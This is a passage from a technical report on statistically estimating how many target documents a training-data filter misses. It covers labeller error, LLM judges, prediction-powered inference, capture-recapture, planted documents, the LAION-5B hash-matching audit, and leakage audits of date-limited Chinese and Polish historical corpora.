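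Agreement varied more between topics than between pairs of labellers, so a developer with a narrow, well-defined target may do better than 0.5. Training and instructions did not help much. Wang and Soergel found little difference between law students and library science students. In an experiment that Webber led, detailed guidelines did not improve agreement between two high school students, although the high school students were more reliable than the law students who had produced the first official labels. These results may not carry over to weapons research, where a labeller without scientific training could easily fail to understand the document.

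Carelessness seems to explain many of the errors. At TREC, teams could appeal a label to the topic authority, the person who defined what counted as relevant. Grossman and Cormack reread documents whose labels the authority had overturned. They thought the original label was plainly wrong in nearly 90% of cases, arguable in about 5%, and right in the remaining 5% or so. But teams were supposed to appeal only clear errors, so honest disagreement is probably more common among labels in general. Labellers also disagree with themselves. Scholer and colleagues found that when TREC labellers judged a document twice, the second label contradicted the first about 15% of the time.

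One remedy is to have several people label each document. At least ten people labelled each of the news comments that Wei and colleagues used, and a comment counted as toxic if half of its labellers thought it was. Having ten people label every document in the largest audit would raise its cost from $30 million to $300 million.

### False alarms and overlooked targets

A labeller can make two kinds of error, marking a harmless document as a target (a false alarm) or failing to recognise a target. Let e be the true elusion rate, s the share of targets that the labeller recognises (sensitivity), and f the share of harmless documents that the labeller wrongly marks. The share of the sample that the labeller marks is then, on average,

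a = es + (1 − e)f.

Solving this for e gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

e = (a − f) / (s − f).

Suppose an expert recognises every target but wrongly marks one harmless document in 10,000 as a target. In 1.5 million labels from the example's kept set, the expert marks about 150 harmless documents and three real misses. Projecting from all 153 gives about 101,000 missed documents and a recall of 49%, when the true figures are 2,000 and 98%. Oard and Webber warn that even a low false-alarm rate can badly inflate the estimate when nearly everything is irrelevant. An auditor therefore can't rely on false alarms and overlooked targets cancelling out.

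The Rogan-Gladen correction subtracts the 150 expected false alarms, which is right on average. But the actual number varies by about 12 from sample to sample, and each extra false alarm adds 660 to the estimated misses. The corrected estimate therefore has a standard error of about 8,000 and falls below zero in about 39% of audits. The auditor also has to know f, the expert's false-alarm rate, very precisely. If f were one in 11,000 instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the corrected estimate would be too low by 9,000.

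A second reading of the marked documents works much better. Reading 153 documents takes less than eight hours, so several experts can read all of them and discuss the doubtful ones. The second readers should not know what the first reader decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue. Its labelling form showed people an automatic verdict, which, according to the paper, pulled their labels towards that verdict. Mixing the 153 documents with a few hundred unmarked ones would hide the first reader's decisions.

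Overlooked targets are a worse problem, because nobody rereads documents labelled as non-targets. If a labeller recognises 80% of targets, the upper bound from a sample of 10,000 with no hits rises from 297,000 missed documents to 297,000 / 0.8, or about 371,000. Dimm suggests that labellers may be especially likely to overlook a target when nearly everything they read is irrelevant, as it is here.

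If the labeller overlooks the same share of targets in the flagged and unflagged sets, the estimate of recall is still correct, because the counts of detected and missed targets are too low by the same proportion. But targets that the filter missed are probably harder to recognise than those it flagged. Suppose the labeller recognises 95% of the flagged targets and 50% of the missed ones. After labelling 10,000 unflagged documents and finding no targets, the auditor would report that recall is at least 24%, when the data only support a lower bound of 14%.

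### Having an authority check the labels

Rereading every unmarked document would double the cost of the audit. Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) proposed a cheaper check in *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*. An authority on the topic rereads a random sample of the documents already labelled, and the auditor uses the result to estimate the first labeller's error rates and adjust for them.

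Such errors distort the estimate more in a stratified sample, where each false alarm counts for many documents. The earlier audit labelled 10,000 documents in each of three score bands. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in the bottom band, and each one adds 94,000 to the estimated misses.

TREC tried the proposal in 2010. The organisers stopped showing the authority the arguments for an appeal, so that it couldn't tell appealed documents from sampled ones, and the success rate of appeals fell from 78% to 38%. Oard and Webber suggest that without an argument the authority may miss an important passage, or that arguments change the authority's idea of what is relevant. Either way, the authority's labels depend on whether it sees an argument.

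The check also depends on finding some of the labeller's errors in the reread sample. This is feasible at the prevalences that Bagdouri and colleagues consider typical of legal search, which start at about 3%. But suppose the first labeller in the running example missed one of the three targets in a sample of 1.5 million. An authority who reread 10,000 of the unmarked documents would have a 0.7% chance of finding it.

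### What an LLM judge costs

An LLM judge is a large language model that labels documents instead of an expert, or before an expert does. A typical web page has 840 tokens, so one judgement might take about 1,500 tokens, including the instructions and a short answer. Prices vary widely between models, so the table uses three round prices.

| Price per million tokens | Judging a sample of 1.5 million | Judging all 990 million kept documents |
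|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $225 | $150,000 |
| $1 | $2,250 | $1.5 million |
| $10 | $22,500 | $15 million |

A judge that writes out its reasoning first could cost several times as much, and judging every document in a corpus of ten billion would cost about ten times as much. Even so, judging the sample costs a tiny fraction of the $30 million that experts would charge. A developer of large models could probably afford to judge the whole kept set with a cheap or mid-priced model.

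In *GPT-4o as the Gold Standard*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was very good at picking out high-quality training text but too expensive to run on a web-scale corpus. They trained a small classifier to imitate it, and the classifier matched its accuracy at less than 1% of the cost. In an audit, though, such a classifier may miss unusual targets that the original model would recognise.

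Judging every kept document eliminates sampling error but not the judge's errors. Wei and colleagues point out that relying on a classifier's labels alone biases the estimate. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of the missed targets and wrongly marks one in 10,000 harmless documents as a target. It then marks about 100,600 kept documents, of which only 1,600 are targets.

One false alarm in 10,000 harmless documents is probably optimistic. Glarou and Jaggi compared their Qwen judge with hand labels for medical pages and found an F1 of 0.89. If its two kinds of error were equally common and the pages were typical, the judge wrongly marked about one harmless page in 100. At that rate, a judge would mark 9.9 million harmless documents in the example's kept set. To show that a judge's rate is below one in 10,000, we would have to test it on about 30,000 harmless documents and find no false alarms.

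### Correcting many model labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines a large number of model labels with a small number of expert ones. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, describe its purpose as getting tighter confidence intervals from a judge that is reasonably accurate but may be biased. The judge labels everything, and experts also label a small random sample. The corrected estimate is

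(share the judge marks overall) − (average of judge label minus expert label in the sample),

where a label is 1 for a target and 0 for a harmless document. If the judge marks too many documents in the sample, the correction lowers the estimate for the whole set by the same proportion. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the expert sample measures the judge's average error without bias.

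When targets are rare, an estimate that is right on average can still be far off for any one sample. In the example, the judge marks 100,600 kept documents as targets. An expert-labelled sample of 10,000 contains on average one of the judge's false alarms and almost never a target. Each false alarm in the sample lowers the estimate by 99,000.

| False alarms in the expert sample | Chance | Corrected estimate of misses |
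|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100,600 |
| 1 | 37% | 1,600 |
| 2 or more | 26% | below zero |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance of this estimate. When the judge labels everything, targets are rare and experts label m documents, it simplifies to about

(f + e(1 − s)) / m.

With expert labels alone, the variance is about e / m, so PPI helps only if f is smaller than es, which means the judge produces fewer false alarms than correct detections. In the example, PPI helps only if the judge wrongly marks fewer than one harmless document in 619,000. If it wrongly marks one in 10,000, the variance is about 50 times as large as without the judge.

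A refinement called PPI++ avoids this damage by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise in large samples as the theoretically best estimator. But the best weight for the example judge is only 1.6%, which is the share of its marked documents that are targets. PPI++ therefore makes little use of the judge's labels and reduces the number of expert labels needed by only 1.3%.

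Using the judge to sort the documents works much better. The auditor has experts read a random 10,000 of the 100,600 documents that the judge marked, which costs $200,000 at $400 an hour. The experts find about 160 targets, so the auditor estimates that the judge has caught 1,600 misses, with a standard error of 120. The best stratified design for 30,000 labels in the previous section had a standard error of 3,700. Reading all 100,600 documents would take about 5,000 hours and cost $2 million, but it would identify the targets among them so that the developer could remove them.

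This is a form of stratified sampling, with one stratum for the documents the judge marked and another for the rest. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) develops a general version, in which researchers divide human labels among strata after a language model has labelled the text. The weak point is again the unmarked stratum, where the 400 targets the judge overlooked are spread among 989.9 million documents, or about one target per 2.5 million documents.

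### What the corrections assume

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several corrections by what must stay the same between the expert-labelled documents and the documents the auditor wants to know about. The paper is mostly about grading language models' answers, but the methods also apply to documents.

| Method | What has to stay the same |
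|---|---|
| PPI | the average difference between the judge's labels and the experts' |
| Conditional calibration, which multiplies the judge's counts by the share that experts confirm | the chance that a document is a target, given the judge's label |
| Rogan-Gladen | the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate |

PPI and conditional calibration can give biased estimates if targets are more common in the expert-labelled set than in the corpus. Lee and colleagues simulated this by holding the true rate at 50% and varying the rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased. A filter auditor cannot measure a judge's sensitivity on a random sample that contains no targets, so a method that works with a specially collected set of targets looks attractive.

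However, Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that Rogan-Gladen estimates have a larger variance than PPI estimates in large samples. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven language-model judges was accurate enough for their corrected estimate to beat expert labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from people's votes between pairs of model answers. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. If a judge makes both kinds of error at the same rate, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that it beats expert labels alone only when that rate is below the true share of targets. For the example's kept set, that means less than one error in 495,000 documents.

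Published uses of the correction show how it fails near zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automatic judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. In an expert-labelled set, the judge had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 others (3.2%). If the judge marked less than 3.2% of pairs, the paper set the corrected estimate to zero. That may be harmless when similar pairs are common, but an auditor who did the same with rare targets could report perfect recall because the judge marked slightly fewer documents than that error rate predicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one error rate for film titles from three labels, and three of its four corrected figures fell below zero.

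In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether a judge's error rates stay the same on new material. The test measured s − f, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Gemma 4 31B graded two smaller models' answers to biology questions, s − f was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. On mathematics questions, the values were 0.67 and 0.64.

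If an auditor measured s − f on one kind of document and its true value on the missed documents was a third of that, as in the biology case, the corrected number of misses would be about a third of the true number. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of material before trusting a correction. An auditor of a web-scale filter can do this for harmless documents, but has no collection of missed targets to measure sensitivity on.

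### The judge's own miss rate

The main difficulty with using a judge to measure a filter is that the estimate depends on s, the share of missed targets that the judge recognises. If experts read everything the judge marked in the example and confirm 1,600 misses, the total number of misses is 1,600 / s.

| Share of missed targets the judge recognises | Total misses | Recall of the filter |
|---|---|---|
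| 95% | 1,700 | 98% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| 50% | 3,200 | 97% |
| 10% | 16,000 | 86% |
| 1% | 160,000 | 38% |

The auditor can measure s on targets from the flagged set, but the judge may find these easier to recognise than the targets the filter missed. Measuring it on missed targets that the judge has already found would give 100% by construction. The only other source in the corpus is the set of documents that both the filter and the judge passed, where targets are even rarer than among all the documents the filter passed. If experts label 10,000 of these and find no targets, there could still be 297,000 left, so the judge might recognise as few as 0.5% of the missed targets. A sample of 1.5 million with no targets would raise that minimum to 44%, but labelling it would cost $30 million, as much as the audit that the judge was supposed to replace.

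Experts have this problem too. A second expert can check the first expert's labels, and a panel can check both, but they may all overlook a type of target that none of them has seen.

### Why a stronger judge still helps

A developer could still benefit from a judge without knowing s exactly, because the developer can remove every missed target that an expert confirms. Removing all 1,600 raises the example filter's recall from 98% to 99.6%, regardless of what the audit can prove about the remaining misses.

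Removing the judge's detections also makes an expert audit easier to pass. It raises the filter's chance of passing a zero-hit test from 5% to 55% when the test is for 98% recall, and from 58% to 90% when it is for 90% recall. The number of expert labels needed is about the same, but the developer is less likely to pay for them and then fail the audit.

How much a judge adds depends on how it differs from the filter. A strong language model may recognise the everyday-language forum posts that a keyword list misses. A judge is more likely to repeat the filter's mistakes if it resembles the filter's classifier or the model that labelled the classifier's training data. Llama labelled that data for the second stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter. The best judge for an audit is therefore one that played no part in building the filter, though even two very different detectors can miss the same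 kinds of documents.

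## Can a second detector or planted documents reveal the misses?

When two detectors search the same corpus, the overlap between their finds gives a clue to how much both have missed. Biologists count wildlife this way. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch another 100 and find marks on 20. Marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so they probably make up a fifth of the lake, which must hold about 500. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, trace this method to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. The basic formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is

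total = A × B / m,

where A and B are the numbers of targets that the two detectors find, and m is the number that both find. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies it to two sets of death records.

People have to verify the hits, because A and B should count only real targets. The filter in the running example flags 10 million documents to catch 98,000 targets, so verifying all of its hits would be expensive. The auditor can avoid this because the filter's estimated recall is A divided by the estimated total, and A cancels to leave m / B. This is the share of the second detector's confirmed targets that the filter also flagged, and a random sample of the second detector's hits is enough to estimate it.

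If the second detector finds 90,000 of the 100,000 targets, the estimate depends on whether the detector and the filter tend to miss the same documents.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that both find | 88,200 | 89,500 |
| Filter's misses that the second detector finds | 1,800 | 500 |
| Targets that neither finds | 200 | 1,500 |
| Estimated total | 100,000 | 98,550 |
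| Estimated misses of the filter (true number: 2,000) | 2,000 | 550 |
| Estimated recall of the filter (true recall: 98%) | 98% | 99.4% |

The formula assumes that the second detector recognises the same share of the filter's misses as of its catches. With shared blind spots, the second detector recognises 91% of the catches but only 25% of the misses. It finds 500 misses, so the formula estimates 500 / 0.91, or about 550, when the true total is about 2,000. An LLM judge has the same problem when the auditor measures its sensitivity on flagged documents.

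The wrong estimate also looks very precise. If the auditor verifies every hit, the standard error is about 7 documents, and the 95% interval for the total runs from about 98,530 to 98,560. The true total is more than 1,400 documents outside that interval.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

Two unrelated detectors can miss many of the same documents. Suppose 96,000 of the targets are easy to recognise, such as papers full of technical terms, and 4,000 are hard. The filter finds all the easy ones and half of the hard ones. The second detector finds 92.7% of the easy ones and a quarter of the hard ones. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the combined overlap is the 89,500 in the table. The detectors agree more often than expected by chance because the same documents are hard for both.

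Detectors trained on similar examples are especially likely to miss the same documents. Two detectors trained on scientific papers, for example, will both do well on papers and badly on forum posts. Oard and Webber raise a related concern about legal search, which they call plausible but speculative. Statistical classifiers are very good at finding documents that resemble the known relevant ones, so their measured recall may overstate how well they find other relevant documents.

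Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they count cases of a disease from several registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that counts based on hospital records are probably too low, because the doctors who code a case in the hospital database often also report it to the other register.

The estimate can also be too high, for example if the developer built the second detector to cover the filter's known weaknesses. But when the filter is good, the overestimate is small. If the filter finds 98,000 of 100,000 targets and the second detector finds 90,000, they must have at least 88,000 in common, so the formula can't give more than about 2,230 misses, when the true number is 2,000. It can give zero if the second detector finds nothing that the filter missed. Capture-recapture therefore gives an estimate that is probably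 too low, and it doesn't give an upper bound. The confirmed misses are a lower bound, which is 500 in the example with shared blind spots.

### What different detectors can add

A second detector is more useful if it relies on different information from the filter. If the filter is a keyword list, the second detector could compare embeddings, which can match pages about the same subject in different words. A detector based on provenance considers only where a page came from, such as a particular forum. A detector could also be trained on a definition of "target" written by other experts, which may cover documents that the filter's training examples left out. People then have to verify all the hits against one agreed definition, or the two detectors' counts will refer to different things.

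In the table, both versions of the second detector have 90% recall, but the one with independent errors finds 1,800 of the filter's misses and the other finds 500. The developer can remove any target documents the second detector finds, even if the estimate of how many remain is wrong.

The auditor can also sort the targets by kind and apply the formula to each kind separately. Of the 4,000 hard targets above, the filter finds 2,000 and the second detector finds 1,000, with 500 found by both. The formula gives 2,000 × 1,000 / 500 = 4,000, which is correct. It is also correct for the easy targets. The study of homeless deaths made separate estimates like this when its two sources differed in features such as age or region. An auditor would need a visible feature that separates hard documents from easy ones, perhaps genre or language.

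Sorting doesn't help with a kind of document that neither detector recognises. Adding 10,000 such documents to the corpus would leave A, B and m unchanged, so the estimate would stay the same.

A third detector makes it possible to allow for dependence between each pair. The usual estimate of the number of targets that all three miss is

(n₁ × n₂ × n₃ × n₁₂₃) / (n₁₂ × n₁₃ × n₂₃),

where n₁ is the number that only the first detector finds, n₁₂ the number that the first and second find but the third doesn't, and so on. This still assumes that any two detectors are as dependent on each other among the targets that the third misses as among those it finds. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain that every such method needs an assumption about the unseen items that the data can't test. Models that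 fit the observed counts equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. If nobody can justify an assumption for a particular dataset, they advise against giving any estimate. That seems right for a web filter whose worst misses may belong to a genre nobody has thought of.

There is one way to guarantee independence, which is to use a random sample as the second detector. Doerfler and colleagues do this to count cancer recurrences among patients in Atlanta, combining hospital reports with a check of 200 randomly chosen patients' records. For a filter, the estimated total would be

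detected targets + (missed targets in the sample / sampling fraction).

Random sampling requires no assumption about which targets the filter misses. But a sample small enough to review will probably contain no missed targets, so the auditor can still only use the elusion test to put an upper bound on the misses.

### Chao's estimator as a stopping rule

With several detectors, an auditor can count how many of them found each target. If most targets turned up only once, there are probably many more that nobody found. If most turned up at least twice, there are probably few. Chao's estimator turns this into a formula:

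total = n + f₁² / (2f₂),

where n is the number of different targets found, f₁ the number found by exactly one detector, and f₂ the number found by exactly two.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) uses Chao's estimator to decide when people searching a document collection can stop. The system combines four different machine-learning classifiers with a fifth member that picks documents at random. Each member proposes documents for a person to label and keeps its own list of the relevant ones. In one example, 120 of the collection's 2,481 documents were relevant. After 500 labels, the system had found 92 of the 120, 40 through only one member and 33 through exactly two. The estimated total number of relevant documents was 92 + 40² / (2 × 33), or about 116, with a 95% interval from 103 to 145.

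Chao's formula gives a lower bound on the total, apart from sampling error, even when some documents are harder to find than others, but it assumes that each detector has only a small chance of finding any given document. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* uses it alongside a version of Lincoln-Petersen because dependence between sources affects Chao's formula less. In the running example with shared blind spots, it gives about 950 misses instead of 550, which is better but still less than half of the true 2,000. With independent errors it gives about 2,560, which is too many. Good filters violate the small-chance assumption, so the result isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

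Bron and colleagues tested their stopping rule in 2,820 simulated reviews of 94 collections, with a recall target of 95%. Reviews that stopped when the point estimate indicated 95% recall had reached the target in only 10% of runs. A more cautious version, which used the upper end of the 95% interval, reached it in 70% of runs, after people had read 40% of the documents on average. Stopping after 200 irrelevant documents in a row reached it in 89% of runs with about the same amount of reading, though this rule was used with a more efficient ranking method.

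A 95% interval should contain the true value more than 70% of the time. One likely reason for the shortfall is that all four classifiers represented documents by the same word counts, so they may have missed the same documents. Another is that the system checked its estimate after every ten labels and stopped the first time it passed, which causes the same bias as repeated elusion tests.

### Planting known targets

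An auditor can plant target documents in the corpus before filtering and count how many survive. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

Planting requires little labelling because the auditor already knows which documents are targets, and it works equally well however rare real targets are. To show 98% recall on one kind of document, the auditor can plant the necessary 149 targets instead of labelling 1.5 million documents to find them. The planted documents have to be separate cases, not several rewrites of the same paper as in the test set of O'Brien and colleagues.

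Planting measures recall only on the planted documents, which may differ from the targets on the web. Suppose the auditor plants 300 documents of each of three kinds. The last two columns give two possible mixtures of real targets.

| Planted documents | Flagged | Recall | Share of real targets, mixture 1 | Share of real targets, mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 297 | 99% | 95% | 60% |
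| Paraphrases in everyday language | 210 | 70% | 4% | 30% |
| Translations | 150 | 50% | 1% | 10% |

The filter's overall recall is 97% for the first mixture and 85% for the second. Its recall over the 900 planted documents is 73%, but that average weights each kind of document by how many the auditor chose to plant.

The auditor can estimate the real mixture from the targets the filter flagged. Suppose the 98,000 detected targets consist of 97,000 papers, 900 everyday texts and 100 translations. Dividing each number by the recall for its kind gives a total of about 99,470 targets, or 1,470 misses. This estimate has a good deal of sampling error, because 3 misses among 300 planted papers are compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.6%, which alone would mean about 2,600 missed papers. The estimate also leaves out any kind of target the auditor didn't plant. Planting gives an upper bound on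 the total number of misses only if every real target is at least as easy to catch as the hardest planted kind, which nobody can check.

Paraphrases and translations are most useful for finding a filter's weaknesses. An auditor could have a language model rewrite a paper without any of a keyword filter's terms, and the filter would miss it. This proves that such a document can get through, but not that anyone has written one.

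A classifier that scores each document separately will give a planted document the same score in the corpus as in an ordinary test set. Planting reveals more than such a test only if the documents go through the whole pipeline, including text extraction, language detection, removal of duplicates and any stage that restores flagged documents. The auditor should record which step removed each planted document, because otherwise the auditor may count one that another step removed as a duplicate as a document the filter caught. The developer also has to delete any remaining planted documents before training.

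Using real targets instead of artificial ones avoids the problem of choosing the mixture. In the Target method, which Cormack and Grossman developed for document review, people label random documents until they find ten relevant ones. They then run the main search without giving the software those ten labels, and stop when it has found all ten. Lewis and colleagues show that this is a special case of their stopping rule. The Target method should reach 70% recall about 97% of the time, and it did in simulations by Bron and colleagues. If a filter flags all ten of ten randomly found targets, its recall is at least 74% with 95% confidence. But at one target in 10,000 documents, finding ten takes about 100,000 labels, so the auditor still needs a large random sample.

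### Matching against lists of known items

An auditor who has a list of known targets can search the kept set for copies of them. The auditor usually converts each item into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares the hashes. An exact hash no longer matches if anything in the file changes, but a perceptual hash can still match an image after small changes.

The best-known audit of this kind was of LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions, that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The non-profit LAION had tried to filter out child sexual abuse imagery with keywords and a classifier. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, tested whether any had got through.

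Thiel described the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The search began with images that the dataset's own classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, compared them with perceptual hashes of known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Thiel then used embeddings to find images similar to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates. A separate classifier screened for abuse images that were on no list. Thiel also compared exact hashes in the dataset with a list from an American child protection organisation.

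According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the study covered more than 32 million entries, about 0.6% of the dataset, and validated 1,008 images. Those images make up about one in 5.8 million entries in the full dataset, so a random sample of 10,000 entries would have had a 0.2% chance of including one. Known-item matching was therefore far better than random sampling at showing that the filter had failed.

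The study could not show how many images the filter had missed. IT World Canada reports that the study called its count a "significant undercount" because the hash lists were incomplete, many links were dead, the original images weren't available, and classifiers of unsafe content were inaccurate. About 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times the study's count.

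LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports checking the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from child protection organisations, as well as hashes from Thiel, and removing 2,236 links. LAION had calculated hashes for the images in early 2023, so it could match some images whose links had since died. It also removed about 65 million entries that combined suspicious keywords with very high scores for explicit content, which made it harder to find the illegal links by comparing the two versions.

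Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel called for withdrawing models that could still produce abuse imagery, and that the company Runway took down an older version of Stable Diffusion.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and uses it to rebut claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. The figure is an upper bound only on working links to images that the organisations already knew about, and if the hash lists are accurate, it is a lower bound on all abuse images in the dataset.

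LAION's figures suggest the lists were incomplete. The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, a British list 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to 2,861, so a little over 600 of the 2,236 links LAION removed must have matched both the Canadian list and Thiel's. The Canadian list had 14 million hashes, yet it matched only about 36% of the links that Thiel's list matched. Some of the others may have been altered copies of images on the Canadian list, which exact hashes can't match. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives a total of 3,100 to 3,200 links, some 900 more than LAION removed. That is probably too low, because the Canadian organisation had helped verify Thiel's finds, so the two lists weren't independent.

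Known-item matching is likely to miss even more in text, because people quote, translate and paraphrase it. Matching against a list of known papers would find copies of those papers but not a forum post that explains the same technique. The auditor can measure the filter's recall on known items by also matching the list against the flagged set, but that figure may be too high if the developer trained the filter on the same items. Searching a historical corpus for modern words that the filter did not use has the same limitation. Each confirmed hit is a passage the filter missed, but finding none puts no upper bound on the number of modern passages in the corpus.

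## What did audits of date-limited corpora find after filtering?

Corpora for models trained only on text from before a chosen year are a good test of what filters miss. The target documents are those written after the cutoff, and the date of a passage is a matter of fact. A preface from 1921 is clearly too late for an 1840 cutoff, while two biologists can disagree about whether a virology paper is dangerous. The builders can also publish the documents their filter missed, which would be reckless for a bioweapons filter.

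A few definitions are still unsettled. For example, *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) instructs an LLM judge to count a secret from before the cutoff as leaked information if it became public only afterward.

For recent web text, a filter can use crawl dates to guarantee that nothing was written after the cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained only on pages that Common Crawl had downloaded by the model's cutoff. A page crawled in 2015 can't contain anything written in 2016, though it may date from the 1990s. This guarantee isn't available for old books, because people scanned and transcribed them long after the cutoff, often from modern editions.

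### Searching with markers the filter didn't use

The first corpus that Liu built for a model of pre-1840 Chinese failed badly at excluding later text. Liu had dated many of the books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty, so the corpus included his collected works. A search for eight markers of late text flagged 327 of 11,980 files, and 22 of those contained so many that they were probably entirely late works.

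For the second corpus, Lüshi-1840, a language model dated 9,643 of the 14,934 candidate books from their title, catalogue category, length and first 160 characters. The other 5,291 belong to Buddhist and Daoist canons, which Liu kept whole. Liu also dropped books with too many late names, and deleted individual paragraphs that mentioned a publisher, a year in the Western calendar or an emperor's reign from 1851 onwards. Removing duplicates left 12,262 books with 1.28 billion characters.

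When Liu counted the late markers again, mentions of Guangxu, the reign from 1875 to 1908, had fallen from 2,633 to zero, and the term for "publishing house" from 268 to zero. Two other reign names still appeared about 2,460 times, because the same characters also occur in ordinary phrases. Eight mentions of a scholar who died in 1907 were genuine leftovers from modern editorial notes. But the cleaning rules look for exactly these markers, so the low counts show only that the rules ran, as Liu points out. Similarly, the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues couldn't miss any of the web pages that had been selected with it.

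A search for markers that the filter rules had not used found several kinds of late text, some of it in colophons, the closing notes that copyists and editors add to a book.

| Late text in the final corpus | Amount | How it got past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Passages dated 1841 to 1850, mostly prefaces | 14 dates in 11 books | The rules covered only reigns from 1851 onwards |
| Later prefaces and colophons, including ones from 1914 and 1921 | no total | They gave the year only in the traditional sixty-year cycle, or used variant characters |
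| Notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic | 2,741 notes | The rules didn't cover this form of note |
| Japanese colophons and prefaces, 1841 to 1928 | 15 in 14 files | Most were in the canons that Liu had kept whole |
| Whole books | at least four | The language model had labelled them as early enough |

The four books make up 0.05% of the corpus. Liu lists them as uncertain because some of the evidence concerns when a book was printed or when its compiler lived. There is no total for the other kinds of late text, so 0.05% isn't an estimate of all the late text that remains. The counts in the table may also be too low. The search for Japanese colophons matched only an era name followed by a year, so it would miss an undated remark by the same editor. Of its 44 matches, 29 were false positives.

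An auditor who labelled whole books would have counted none of the 2,741 notes as a miss, because the medical classic itself is old enough to belong in the corpus.

Liu also inspected 150 of the books that the language model had labelled as early enough, taking 90 from the groups where errors were most likely. One was probably an error and another was doubtful, so Liu added a rule that catches both. Liu warns that this sample doesn't estimate the error rate of the final corpus. The first count is too high because the sample favoured risky books, and a recount with the new rule would be too low because Liu wrote the rule to fit these books. A random sample of 150 from the final corpus would have had only a 5% chance of including any of the four late books. If it had contained no late books, the corpus could still have contained about 245.

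Another Chinese model had a much larger leak. According to Liu, the developer of a small model with a cutoff of 1424 later found that 19% of its training documents contained an editorial layer from the eighteenth century.

### What library records revealed

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918. More than 99% of the corpus comes from scans in the Internet Archive, and the rest comes from Wolne Lektury, a Polish library of transcribed literature.

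Good markers of late text were hard to find. "Hitler" and "Gestapo" were reliable, but "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish words for tank and aeroplane were already in use by 1918. Years could also mislead, because scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopedia, and a loan from 1908 ran until 1968. Kocur therefore removed a document for its dates only if the document also used enough of the spelling that became standard after 1918. Filtering reduced the number of documents containing "Hitler" from 331 to zero, but this again shows only that the filter applied its rules, not that it caught all the late text.

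A filter that looks for modern words would miss a modern book that avoids them, so Kocur also checked where 3,978 of the scans came from. Thirteen were from the Internet Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of them. Kocur then read documents that the rules were likely to misjudge and found one more leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920.

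The known leftovers are all in the small transcribed source. Kocur had removed 277 of its documents, mainly using the library's division into literary periods. But the library assigns a translation to the period of the original work, even if the translation is much later. After training the models, Kocur read the library's record for each of the 2,714 remaining documents and found 90 that were certainly too late, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. These 90 hold 0.04% of the bytes in the whole corpus. Kocur then counted every translation whose translator lived past 1918 and every other work whose author did, which gave 1,116 documents, or 0.38% of the bytes.

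If the library's records are right, 0.38% is an upper limit on late text from this source. Every late work or translation must have a writer or translator who was alive after 1918, so it is among the 1,116 even if it doesn't contain the word "Hitler". The crawl date in *DatedGPT* gives a similar guarantee, because a page must be written before anyone can download it.

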